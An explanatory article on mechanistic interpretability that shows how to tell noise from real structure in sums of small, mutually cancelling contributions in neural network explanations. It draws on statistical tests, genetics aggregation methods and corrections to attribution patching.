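# Small, mutually cancelling contributions in explanations of neural networks: telling noise from structure

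## Explanations as sums, and where small opposing terms come from

Interpretability research tries to explain why a neural network produced a particular output, and many of its explanations are sums. Researchers split the output into signed contributions from sources such as attention heads, learned features, single weights or training examples. Usually a few contributions are large, and the rest form a long tail of small positive and negative ones that largely cancel. Researchers often call this tail noise and drop it. Several different things can produce such a tail, and "noise" has at least four meanings, so the claim that the tail is noise has to be made more specific before anyone can test it.

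Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, give an example small enough to follow in full. They trained a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with one layer and about 2.9 million parameters, and looked at how it completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter. The model processes text as fragments called tokens, and after the token "IN" it correctly predicts "E". Its score for each candidate token, called a logit, is the sum of contributions from three paths. The direct path carries the current token and its position straight to the output. The attention path brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP path runs through a multilayer perceptron, a block of simple nonlinear units.

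None of the three paths ranks "E" first. The direct path gives its highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION", which would make the non-word ACETYLCHOLINATION. "E" wins because it is the one continuation that every path scores fairly high. Invented numbers show how this can happen:

| | "Mrs" | "ely" | "ATION" | "E" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 5 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Attention path | −2 | 5 | −1 | 3 |
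| MLP path | −3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Logit | 0 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

If an investigator kept only the strongest score from each path, the three wrong tokens would tie at 5 and "E" would have no score.

The pattern also appears in Pythia-2.8b, a model about a thousand times larger. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how it completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads read the subject and raise the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", regardless of the question. Others read the word "country" and raise the scores of "Italy", "Spain" and other countries, whichever landmark is named. Most of these mechanisms cannot answer the question alone, but together they raise "Italy" the most.

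### How a logit becomes a sum

The additive form follows from the architecture. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream, a vector that runs through the whole network at each token position. Every attention head and every MLP reads from this vector and adds its own output to it. At the end, the model takes the dot product of the accumulated vector with a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary, the token's unembedding, and the result is that token's logit. Write o₁, …, oₙ for the vectors that the components add (the embedding of the current token counts as one of them) and u for the unembedding of the token in question. Then

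logit = u · (o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ) = u · o₁ + u · o₂ + … + u · oₙ

and each product on the right is one contribution. Most models also rescale the final vector just before this step, but for a given prompt the investigator can treat the rescaling as a fixed factor. Researchers call this way of reading off contributions direct logit attribution. It captures only direct effects: if a head matters because it changes what a later head reads, the effect appears under the later head's name.

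Exact sums of this kind can contain a great deal of cancellation. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, computed them for eighteen models, down to single MLP units and attention channels. The contributions against the predicted token came to a median of seven times the net (the signed total), so a net of 1 would mean roughly 8 in favour and 7 against. With this much cancellation, the number of components that "carry" a prediction depends heavily on the denominator. It was dozens when contributions were measured as shares of the net, but three thousand to two hundred thousand when they were measured as shares of the gross (the sum of absolute values).

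A list of contributions doesn't show what the model would do without one of them, so the investigator has to intervene to find out. Ablation removes a component, or replaces its value with a reference value such as its average, and measures what changes. If setting a head's output to zero lowers a logit from 5 to 4.2, the head's effect in that context was 0.8. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another input. If copying one head's output from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" changed the answer from Rome to Paris, that would be strong evidence that the head carries the identity of the landmark. Patching thousands of components one at a time is slow, so attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients. It multiplies the slope of the output with respect to an activation by the change in that activation. A slope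 of 0.5 and a change of 2 give an estimate of 1, even if the slope varies between the two activation values.

Because single MLP units often respond to several unrelated things, investigators also break activations into components that the architecture does not supply. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For example, the activation on "Paris" might become 3 times a "French" direction plus 2 times a "capital city" direction. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP and uses such features to predict the MLP's output. Neither method is perfect, and the part it fails to reconstruct is called the error term. If the MLP outputs (3.0, 1.0) and the transcoder predicts (2.8, 1.1), the error term is (0.2, −0.1), and the sum equals the model's real output only if the investigator includes that term. Turner and colleagues add the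 error term back to the logits at every token but give it no score, since it belongs to no single weight.

They score virtual weights instead. A virtual weight is the direct linear effect of one interpretable unit on another, calculated by multiplying the matrices between them. If one feature writes to the residual stream along (1, 0) and a later one reads along (0.6, 0.8), the virtual weight between them is 0.6. Each pair of units has its own virtual weight, so the one-layer model's 2.9 million parameters yield about 331 million virtual weights.

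### Where the small terms come from

Much of the tail comes from crowding. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so with more features than that some directions must overlap, and reading one feature also picks up a little of others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the reading of feature i as

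vᵢ · h = (vᵢ · wᵢ) fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (vᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + vᵢ · ξ

Here h is the hidden vector, fⱼ the value of feature j, wⱼ the direction that stores it, vᵢ the direction that reads feature i, and ξ whatever the features don't model. The middle sum is cross-talk. Their example has three features in a plane, with unit directions 120 degrees apart, so each pair of directions has a dot product of −½. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero) removes the cross-talk. If all three are active with value 1, every reading is 1 − ½ − ½ = 0, so the model cannot distinguish this input from one with no active features.

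With more features, the overlap is spread across more pairs. For d unit-length directions in m dimensions, the squared overlaps between distinct directions, counting each pair both ways, sum to at least d(d − m)/m. The ACETYLCHOLINE model has 4,096 output tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. If its output directions had unit length, their root-mean-square overlap would be at least about 0.06. That is small for any one pair, but there are more than eight million pairs. An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour and exists because so many connections share the residual stream's limited dimensions.

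Cross-talk between unrelated features looks close to random, but cross-talk between related features can have structure. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained autoencoders to compress a record of which of 10,000 words occur in a passage of text. The direction for "December" overlapped with the one for "Christmas", and when both words were present the overlap helped to reconstruct "Christmas". When all twelve months were present, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancelled. Someone who saw only such a passage would find twelve terms of mixed sign that sum to nearly zero, and might well dismiss them as noise, even though their arrangement follows the calendar. The effect extended to less regular cases. In 81% of the held-out passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reconstruction of that word.

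Measurement adds small terms of its own and can make large ones look small. Suppose a ReLU unit's input is 0.5 below the point where the unit switches on. The slope there is zero, so attribution patching estimates an effect of zero, but a real patch that raises the input by 2 would make the unit output 1.5. Averages also need enough data to determine even the sign of an effect. Turner and colleagues found that a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and that for some weights a billion tokens were not enough to distinguish the average effect from zero.

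Other opposing terms reflect components that actually push the output in different directions. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word, and decomposes that word's logit. Attention in layers 25 to 27 contributes negatively, more strongly with the prohibition than without it, while the feed-forward networks (MLPs) contribute positively at every late layer. These contributions offset each other, but an explanation that left out either side would misdescribe how the model produces its output.

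Terms can also cancel because one component erases what another wrote. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that some components free up space in the residual stream by writing the negative of what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this in a four-layer model. One head in the first layer writes a vector, and two layers later six of the eight heads together remove about 91% of it. When the researchers stopped those six heads from reading the first-layer head's output, about 85% of the erasure at that layer disappeared, so the later heads are responding to the earlier one, not opposing it by coincidence. This is compensation, in which the network's computation systematically moves one term to offset another. It can mislead anyone who reads the terms singly. On a prompt about a cupboard, direct logit attribution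 indicated that the first-layer head raised "bottom" over "top", but it gave the same result when the head received unrelated text.

Some cancellation comes only from the choice of decomposition, which can split a contribution of 1 into 11 and −10. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no preferred coordinates, so rotating it, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. For example, if the final vector is (11, −10) and the unembedding vector is (1, 1), the two coordinates contribute 11 and −10 to a logit of 1. Rotating both vectors clockwise by 45 degrees turns them into roughly (0.71, −14.85) and (1.41, 0). The contributions are then 1 and 0, which give the same logit without any cancellation.

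Heads and tokens are less arbitrary than coordinates, but the investigator still has to choose how finely to divide the sum. Splitting a term can raise the gross but never lower it, and the net doesn't change. In the one-layer model, a feature that fires on line breaks receives information about position both directly and through attention. Turner and colleagues found that the two inputs almost mirror each other (a fitted slope of −0.993, with r² of 0.912) and add up to a roughly constant bias. Listed separately, they look like important opposing influences, and reading the feature's behaviour from the direct position weights was misleading. The zero point is also a convention. A component that adds 5 to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. It contributes 5 to each token in raw logits, but nothing under Oskin's accounting, which subtracts the average unembedding first.

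### Four meanings of "noise"

The literature uses the word "noise" loosely. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call interference weights "essentially noise" but also "real", because they connect features in the model. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which tests a scoring method on the same kind of toy model, aims to find the important virtual weights and ignore "their noisy complement". Neither usage is wrong, but a reader cannot tell from the word alone what evidence would support calling something noise.

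Sometimes "noise" means that the estimate of a component's contribution is wrong. The remedy is to measure again, either with a real patch instead of a gradient or with more data. Deleting the component from the network would be the wrong test, because the suspected error is in the measurement. A result that is "not significant" may mean that the effect is tiny or that there were too few data, so Turner and colleagues separately check whether the whole confidence interval lies within a range that counts as practically zero.

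In a second use, the term's value is correct but has no practical effect on the output. For example, raising a token's logit from −20 to −18 makes no practical difference when the leading token has a logit of 10. This can be tested by ablating the term on inputs where the component is active and comparing the model's output probabilities before and after.

"Noise" can also mean a harmful effect that training did not remove. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output raises the score for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight makes the prediction worse wherever it has any influence. Measuring how much the output changes without the weight cannot show that it is harmful, because removing a helpful weight changes the output too. The investigator has to use the correct answers to check whether removing the weight lowers the loss (the model's average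 prediction error). *Matryoshka attribution* reports that a pruned version of the toy model has a lower loss than the original.

The last meaning is a term that nobody has explained, and the standard example is the transcoder's error term. This meaning describes the investigator's knowledge more than the network. One can test whether the remainder contains information by checking, for instance, whether it varies predictably with the input or whether a random vector of the same size would have the same effect on the output.

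A term can be noise in one of these senses and not in another. The "utions" weight is an exact product of matrices and its origin is fairly well understood, so it is neither an estimation error nor unexplained. But it is harmful over the training data, and it has almost no effect on ACETYLCHOLINE because the other paths outweigh it. The switched-off ReLU unit has the wrong score but may have a large effect. An error term may be unexplained and still matter to the prediction. The month terms sum to almost zero when all twelve are present, but "December" alone is useful.

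Olah and colleagues define an interference weight in two ways, which can give different results for the same weight. The first compares the observed weight with the weight an ideal network, free of superposition, would have. The second measures how the loss changes when the weight is removed. Suppose the observed weight is 0.7 and the ideal one is 0.5. Under the first definition, 0.2 of the weight is interference. Under the second, the whole weight may be worth keeping, since removing it would also remove the useful 0.5. Size does not separate useful weights from interference weights either, because their magnitudes overlap, both in the more realistic toy model from Olah and colleagues and in an earlier study of a real one-layer transformer.

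## Measuring cancellation and comparing it with chance

To measure how far a set of contributions cancels, an investigator can divide the size of the net by the gross. For contributions c₁, …, cₙ,

net-to-gross ratio = |c₁ + … + cₙ| / (|c₁| + … + |cₙ|)

The ratio is 1 if all the terms have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely. In the invented table for ACETYLCHOLINE, the three paths contribute 3, 3 and 4 to "E", so the ratio is 1. They contribute 5, −2 and −3 to "Mrs", so the net and the ratio are both 0. Oskin's measure has a different denominator but is easy to convert to this ratio. If the contributions against a token total seven times the net, those for it total eight times the net, so the gross is fifteen times the net and the ratio is about 0.07.

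### The net that random signs would give

A low ratio is not surprising in itself, because any long list of terms with mixed signs will largely cancel. The useful comparison is with the net that random signs would give. Keep the size of each term, a₁, …, aₙ, and let a fair coin decide its sign, with a separate toss for each term. The net then averages zero over many rounds of tosses, so its variance is the average of its square. Squaring the sum gives each aᵢ² once, plus cross terms such as ±2a₁a₂. Two independent coins agree as often as they disagree, so the cross terms average to zero and only the squares remain:

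standard deviation of the net = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

The chance spread is the square root of the sum of the squared terms. For example, 400 terms of size 0.05 have a gross of 20, and their squares add up to 400 × 0.0025 = 1, so the chance spread is 1.0. A net of 0.9 is consistent with chance, since it requires only 209 positive terms and 191 negative ones. A net of 6 requires 260 and 140. Random signs would almost never produce a net six chance spreads from zero, so the terms must share a direction. The ratio of net to gross is still only 0.3, and someone who looked only at the ratio might describe this tail as mostly cancellation.

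When n terms have equal sizes, the chance spread divided by the gross is 1/√n, so whether a given ratio of net to gross is unusual depends on the number of terms in the tail. A ratio of 0.045 is ordinary for 400 equal terms but nine chance spreads from zero for 40,000. When sizes are unequal, the effective number of terms is the square of the gross divided by the sum of squares, and a single large term can greatly reduce it. Adding one term of size 3 to the 400 small ones raises the chance spread from 1.0 to about 3.2 and lowers the effective number from 400 to about 53. A shared direction contributing 3 across the small terms would then pass as ordinary, so investigators should set aside the large terms before comparing the tail with chance.

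The choice of token also affects the comparison with chance. A language model's predicted token is the one with the highest logit in a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. If all those logits were independent random sums, the highest would still lie a little over four chance spreads above zero. Oskin's ratio of 0.07, spread evenly over 3,000 components, would be 3.7 chance spreads, so picking the highest of 50,000 random sums would be enough to produce it without any shared direction. An investigator can avoid this problem by fixing the token in advance.

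A single net close to zero is weak evidence in the other direction. In the example with 400 equal terms, random signs give a net of exactly zero about 4% of the time, and a net no larger than 0.1 in size about 12% of the time. Five nets this small in a row would happen about once in 40,000 attempts if the signs were random and independent for each input. If the contributions hardly change from one input to the next, the later results only repeat the first coincidence.

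### Cancellation that holds across inputs

To find out whether the terms really offset each other, the investigator can look at how they vary over many inputs. The variance of a sum obeys an exact identity:

Var(c₁ + … + cₙ) = Var(c₁) + … + Var(cₙ) + 2 × [the sum of Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ) over all pairs]

If the terms vary independently, their covariances are zero and the variance of the net equals the sum of the separate variances. If the net varies less than this, the terms cancel more than they would by chance, because some tend to fall when others rise. If it varies more, the terms move together. Constant contributions don't affect the comparison, because variance measures only departures from the average.

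The individual covariances can be far too small to notice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of 400 terms has a standard deviation of 0.05 over the inputs. Their variances add up to 1. If their sum has a variance of only 0.25, the covariances must contribute −0.75, which corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.002 across the 79,800 pairs. Together these correlations remove three quarters of the variance, but detecting one of that size in a single pair would take hundreds of thousands of inputs.

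A permutation test can show whether a shortfall like this exceeds sampling error. *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) explains the method with the weight and fuel economy of five cars, which have a correlation of −0.64. Shuffling one of the two columns in all 120 possible ways shows which correlations can arise by chance. Of the 120 orderings, 14 give a correlation at least as negative, so the five cars are poor evidence of a relationship. For a tail, the investigator shuffles each term's values across the inputs, using a separate shuffle for each term, and recalculates the variance of the net. This keeps each term's set of values but breaks any relationship between the terms. Repeating it a thousand times gives the range of variances expected if the terms were independent. With 200 inputs and a roughly normal net, most of the shuffled variances would fall within 20% of the sum of the separate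 variances, so a variance 75% below that sum would be easy to distinguish from chance.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a newline feature whose two position inputs nearly mirror each other, a real case of cancellation with only two terms. With the variance of one input set to 1, the fitted slope (−0.993) and r² (0.912) give the other a variance of about 1.08 and the pair a covariance of −0.993. If the inputs were independent, their sum would have a variance of 2.08. Adding twice the covariance (−1.99) reduces this to about 0.095, less than 5% of the independent value.

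Turner and colleagues measured this at every position of 271 contexts: the 31 with the strongest activations, 120 others in which the feature was active and 120 random ones. The positions are not independent observations, because the direct input follows the same curve in every context. A p-value that treated them as independent would be much too small, though the effect is so large that this hardly matters. Both inputs depend on position, in nearly opposite ways. Neither is computed from the other, so the cancellation is not one component's response to another's output. Their sum is small but not negligible, reaching at most about 30% of the level at which the feature switches on.

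### Weak signals spread over many terms

Conversely, a tail of insignificant terms does not show that nothing is there. Effects vary from input to input, so even exact measurements on a sample of inputs only estimate a component's average effect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed exact patching effects for every connection in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences where the model has to work out who receives something. A connection's effect varied widely between sentences from the same source. They recommend bootstrapping, which means resampling the original dataset many times with replacement and repeating the whole analysis on each new dataset to see how much the results change.

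Suppose that 400 terms each have a true average of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.05 across inputs, and that an investigator has 25 inputs. The standard error of each average is 0.05/√25 = 0.01, so a typical term has a z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 0.5. At the usual 5% threshold, about 32 of the 400 terms would be significant, compared with 20 by chance alone. If the investigator corrects for the 400 tests by dividing the threshold by 400, most likely none will remain significant.

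The sum is significant even though the individual terms are not. Its true average is 400 × 0.005 = 2. Its standard deviation on a single input is 0.05 × √400 = 1, so over 25 inputs its standard error is 0.2 and its z-score is 10. An explanation that dropped every insignificant term would omit a contribution of 2 to the logit, enough to multiply the token's odds against a rival by about seven.

The figure of 10 depends on the terms varying independently. Independence is a convenient default, but it is often false for components that read the same input. If every pair of terms has correlation ρ, the variance of the sum grows by a factor of 1 + 399ρ, and the z-score falls accordingly:

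| Correlation between terms | Standard deviation of the sum on one input | z-score of the sum over 25 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |

The investigator can account for the correlations without guessing ρ by calculating the net for each input and then the standard error of those 25 nets.

Summing the terms reveals small effects only if they share a direction. Suppose the true averages are positive for some terms and negative for others, with a standard deviation of 0.005 between terms and a total of zero. The sum will not reveal these effects however many inputs are used, but they can be detected because they repeat across separate sets of inputs. The investigator splits the inputs into two halves, estimates every term separately in each half, and correlates the two lists of 400 estimates. If the estimates were only sampling error, a term that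 was positive in one half would be equally likely to be positive or negative in the other.

With 25 inputs in each half, the error in each estimate is again 0.01, and the expected correlation is the share of the variance that the two lists have in common:

0.005² / (0.005² + 0.01²) = 0.2

For 400 independent terms, the standard error of the correlation is about 1/√400 = 0.05, so a correlation of 0.2 is four standard errors from zero. With a hundred inputs in each half, the expected correlation would rise to 0.5. These numbers are also invented, and they assume that the errors of different terms are independent. If the terms moved together in 20 groups of 20, there would be only about 20 independent comparisons, and the standard error would be over 0.2. A correlation of 0.2 would then be less than one standard error from zero. The two halves also need substantively different prompts, because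 paraphrases of the same prompts would make their errors agree.

A positive result can establish with confidence that the tail as a whole has a repeatable pattern, yet leave it largely unclear which terms contribute to that pattern. In this example, even after pooling all 50 inputs, only a third of the variance between the estimates reflects real differences between the terms.

### What geneticists learned about opposite signs

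Genetics has dealt with this problem for years. Many variants in a gene are so rare that no study has enough carriers to test them one at a time, so researchers test all the variants in a region together. As Boutry, Helaers and colleagues (2023), in *Rare variant association on unrelated individuals in case–control studies using aggregation tests*, explain, most of the methods start from a score for each variant,

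Sⱼ = Σᵢ gᵢⱼ (yᵢ − μᵢ)

where gᵢⱼ is the number of copies of variant j that person i carries, yᵢ is the person's trait or disease status, and μᵢ is the value predicted without the genetic data. The score is positive if carriers tend to have more of the trait than expected, and negative if they have less. A burden test adds the scores and then squares the total. A variance-component test squares each score first and then adds:

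Burden statistic = (Σⱼ wⱼSⱼ)²  Variance-component statistic = Σⱼ wⱼ²Sⱼ²

The weights wⱼ let researchers give more influence to some variants, typically the rarest. Apart from the weights, the burden statistic is the square of a net, so opposite effects cancel in it. They can't cancel in the variance-component statistic because squares are never negative. Workshop slides titled *Rare variant association analysis* (2025) compare this to flipping many biased coins. If half the coins favour heads and half favour tails, the total number of heads looks fair, but the counts for individual coins are more spread out than they would be for fair coins.

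Neither test is better in every case. Suppose a region has sixteen variants with equal weights, and each score would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 if the variants had no effect:

| Sixteen scores | Net, in chance spreads | Sum of squares (expected by chance: 16, give or take about 6) |
|---|---|---|
| All +1 | 4 | 16 |
| Eight at +2, eight at −2 | 0 | 64 |
| All +2 | 8 | 64 |

A burden test gives strong evidence in the first row, where the sum of squares is exactly what would be expected by chance, but no evidence in the second.

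Wu, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Rare-Variant Association Testing for Sequencing Data with the Sequence Kernel Association Test*, introduced SKAT, the best-known variance-component test. They objected that burden tests assume every variant pushes the trait in the same direction. They expected most variants in a region to have little or no effect, and the rest to include both harmful and protective ones. In their main simulations, about 26 of a region's roughly 605 variants affected the trait, and between half and all of those 26 raised it. For traits measured on a continuous scale, SKAT's power (its chance of detecting a real effect) stayed about the same whatever the mix of positive and negative effects. The burden tests lost a great deal of power when the effects were mixed.

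For yes-or-no traits such as a disease, SKAT lost some power too, though less than the burden tests. Wu and colleagues attribute this to protective variants being rarer among patients and therefore harder to observe. They also found that the simplest burden test, which counts variants, worked best when half of the rare variants in a short region mattered and all of them acted in the same direction. SKAT's advantage was less clear on real data than the main simulations might suggest. With 93 variants and blood-fat measurements from 3,476 people, it gave much smaller p-values than two of the burden tests but a slightly larger one than the simple count.

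Researchers seldom know in advance which situation they face, so some methods combine the two tests. SKAT-O, which Boutry and colleagues also describe, takes a weighted average of the burden and SKAT statistics, tries a range of weights, and corrects the p-value for trying several. Running both tests and reporting the smaller p-value without a correction produces too many false positives. The choice of test can greatly change the p-value, as it did when five aggregation tests were run on the same data in *Genes associated with genetic and rare lung diseases*.

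For a network explanation, the genetic variants correspond to components, the people to inputs, and each score to a component's average contribution. Reporting only that the tail's contributions sum to nearly zero amounts to running a burden test, which doesn't rule out a signal made up of positive and negative contributions. The comparison is limited because the contributions on a single input often add up to the logit exactly, so there is no need to infer their sum. The statistical question arises when we generalise from the inputs studied to others.

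Adaptive burden tests estimate the direction of each variant's effect, then reverse the negative ones so that the effects add up. Testing the total on the same data would make any tail look significant, since terms with their signs removed can't cancel. The tests allow for this by repeating the whole procedure on shuffled data. If the data are in two halves, it is simpler to take the signs from one half and apply them to the estimates from the other. If the true averages in the earlier example were all either 0.005 or −0.005, about 69% of the signs from the first half would be right, and the re-signed sum in the second half would lie nearly four standard errors above zero.

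### The sign-flip test and its failures

The square-root benchmark gives a spread but not an exact probability, and with few terms or very unequal ones the normal curve can be a poor guide. A sign-flip test uses the actual terms instead. The steps are:

1. Fix the set of terms and the statistic (usually the net) before looking at the result.
2. Calculate the statistic for the real data.
3. Give every term a new random sign, recalculate the statistic, and do this 999 times.
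4. Add the real value to the list, and report what share of the 1,000 values are at least as far from zero as the real one. That share is the p-value.

With few terms, the investigator can try every combination of signs. Ronald Fisher, who proposed the test in 1935, used Charles Darwin's measurements of maize plants, and Hemerik repeats the calculation with six pairs of these plants. The height differences between crossed and self-fertilised plants, in inches, are 5.75, −8.375, 1, 2, 0.75 and 2.875. The net is 4 and the gross is 20.75. Of the 64 possible sign patterns, 44 give a total at least as far from zero as 4, so the p-value is 0.69 and the six pairs provide no evidence of a difference. For the 400 terms of size 0.05, a net of 0.9 would have a p-value of about 0.4. A net of 6 would almost certainly have a p-value of 0.001, the smallest possible with 1,000 values.

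Hemerik lists two assumptions, that the values are independent and that each varies symmetrically about its mean. *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) proves that a sign-flip test of this kind becomes exact in large samples even if the contributions are very skewed. More data doesn't fix a lack of independence, though, and the contributions of a network's components are seldom independent. Suppose the 400 terms form 20 groups of 20, and the terms in each group share a sign because their components read the same earlier token. There are then only 20 coin tosses, each worth 1.0, and the true chance spread is √20, or about 4.5. The net of 6 that seemed overwhelming is only 1.3 spreads from zero. An investigator can also create this error by choosing a finer decomposition. Splitting each of 20 terms into 20 equal parts adds no evidence, but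 a test that flips the parts separately counts them as 20 times as much data.

An investigator with many inputs can account for correlations between terms by flipping signs input by input instead of term by term. All the contributions on one input are multiplied by the same random sign, which preserves the correlations between them, and each term's average is then recalculated. The squared sum of these averages serves as a burden test, and the sum of their squares as a variance-component test. The inputs must be independent of one another, but the contributions within an input need not be. Flipping inputs tests whether the average contributions differ from zero, rather than whether the signs on one output look random, as flipping terms does.

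When terms must add up to a fixed total, arithmetic alone produces cancellation. The weights that an attention head gives to earlier tokens always sum to 1, so if one rises by 0.1, the others must fall by a total of 0.1. If someone subtracts the average of 400 contributions from each one, the results sum to zero on every input. The variance test will then show perfect cancellation, and a sign-flip test will treat the fixed zero as one random outcome among many. Neither result is evidence about the network. Subtracting the average unembedding, as Oskin does, has a similar but milder effect. It forces each component's contributions to sum to zero over the whole vocabulary, so a comparison across tokens would find cancellation, but a comparison across components for a single token need not. It is safest to test the contributions before any centring, or to impose the same constraint on the randomised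 data.

How the investigator picks the tail can also distort the result. Choosing terms with small absolute values on a single input doesn't bias a test that flips signs, because flipping a term's sign doesn't change its size. But choosing by signed value does bias the test. If an explanation keeps the 20 strongest supporting terms and calls everything else the tail, the tail has lost positive terms but no negative ones, so its net will be too low. With terms of size 0.05, removing those 20 lowers the net by a full chance spread.

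Choosing the tail by average size over the same inputs used for the test causes a subtler problem. Suppose the terms are pure sampling error, with an error of 0.01 in each half of the data, and the tail contains those whose overall average is below 0.005 in size. A term that came out at +0.01 in the first half is in the tail only if it came out negative in the second. The correlation between the halves should be zero, but for the selected terms it is about −0.73. A bias that large would hide a real mixed-sign signal with an expected correlation of 0.2. The larger terms, which the investigator keeps, have the reverse problem, which geneticists call the winner's curse. A term is more likely to pass a threshold if its error increases its size, so the estimates that pass tend to be too large. To measure this, *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis* compares average estimates over all simulated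 datasets with averages over only the significant ones. With enough data, an investigator can avoid both problems by choosing the tail on one set of inputs and testing it on others.

### Reproducible but not useful

A tail that passes these tests contains something repeatable, but repeatable effects can be trivial. Hemerik warns that with a large sample, an effect too small to matter can have a very small p-value. If a term averages 0.0005 and has a standard deviation of 0.05, a million independent inputs give it a z-score of 10, although removing it would change the token's odds by only about 0.05%. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens per estimate and found that a weight's effect on the loss could be statistically significant but still negligible. A repeatable effect can also be harmful. The weight from "IN" to "utions" has the same value on every input, so it would pass any split-half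 test, but it makes the model's predictions worse.

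## Checking that small scores are not measurement errors

The tests for cancellation assume that the scores are accurate. A score that is wrong in the same way on every input will match across both halves of a split-half test, and adding more inputs will not correct it. Patching effects are the main concern because investigators usually estimate them from gradients instead of measuring them. A component with a large effect can then receive a small score because the estimate is poor.

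Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter model on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and activation patching would need a separate run for each. Attribution patching scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass:

1. Run the model on the original prompt, for example one that asks for Barcelona's country, and store every activation.
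2. Run it on a second prompt, for example one about Beijing, and store those activations too.
3. Work backwards from the output score on the original prompt to find its slope with respect to each activation.
4. For each component, multiply the change in activation between the two prompts by the slope.

If a component's activation is a on the original prompt and a + δ on the second, and M is the output score, then

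true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)  estimate = δ · ∇M(a)

Researchers usually check the highest-scoring components by actually patching them, so they soon discover scores that are too large. They rarely patch low-scoring components, so scores that are too small go unnoticed.

### Large effects with small scores

Kramár and colleagues looked for these missed components and found two causes. One is a flat region like that of the switched-off ReLU unit. An attention head compares a query vector with a key vector for each earlier token, and a function called softmax turns the results into weights. If the head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, a slight change to the query barely changes the weights, so the slope is close to zero. A real patch may still move the weight to another token. In Pythia-12B, many of the missed components were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed the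 attention weights. The remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly with the patched query or key, and to use the slope only for the rest of the network.

The other cause is cancellation within a single score. A component affects the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that use its output. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, so the total is 0.5. If the gradient gives the correct direct effect but overstates the indirect one by 10%, at −4.95, the score is 0.05, a tenth of the true total. Comparing the net and gross of a list of scores would not reveal this error, because each score already adds the direct and indirect effects together.

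To deal with this, Kramár and colleagues propose GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. If s₁, …, s_L are the resulting estimates for a component,

GradDrop score = (|s₁| + … + |s_L|) / (L − 1)

The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the component's own layer removes its whole effect. Suppose the model in the example has 11 layers and the entire indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 5. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other nine leaves 0.05. The score is (5 + 0.45)/10 = 0.545, which is close to the true 0.5. This is partly luck, since the same component would score 0.17 in a model with 41 layers. GradDrop ranks such a component higher as a candidate for real patching, but does not measure its effect.

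As evidence that cancellation caused the misses, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each component's direct effect by the size of its total effect. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with a direct effect. Two of the most serious misses that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, so their indirect effects must have opposed the direct ones and been several times larger than the total. A third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths, which the ratio does not measure. All three were neurons in one model on one pair of prompts, so they show that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

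GradDrop also helped less when scores were averaged over many prompts, because paths that nearly cancel on one prompt often do not on another. Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for neurons on a large set of prompts.

### Correcting for curvature

A more general approach is to estimate the error itself. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, start from the Taylor expansion of the true effect:

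M(a + δ) − M(a) = δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes as the activation changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The matrix can be enormous, but the correction needs only its product with δ, and a second backward pass through the gradient calculation supplies this product. The reliability score compares the correction with the original estimate:

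R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |δ · ∇M(a)|

A high R means that the estimate is unreliable, despite the name. Suppose a component has a single activation that changes by 2, the slope is 0.1 and the second derivative is 0.4. Attribution patching gives 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The correction is ½ × 0.4 × 2² = 0.8, so R is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and the corrected estimate is 1.0. If the true effect is 1.1, the correction reduces the error from 0.9 to 0.1.

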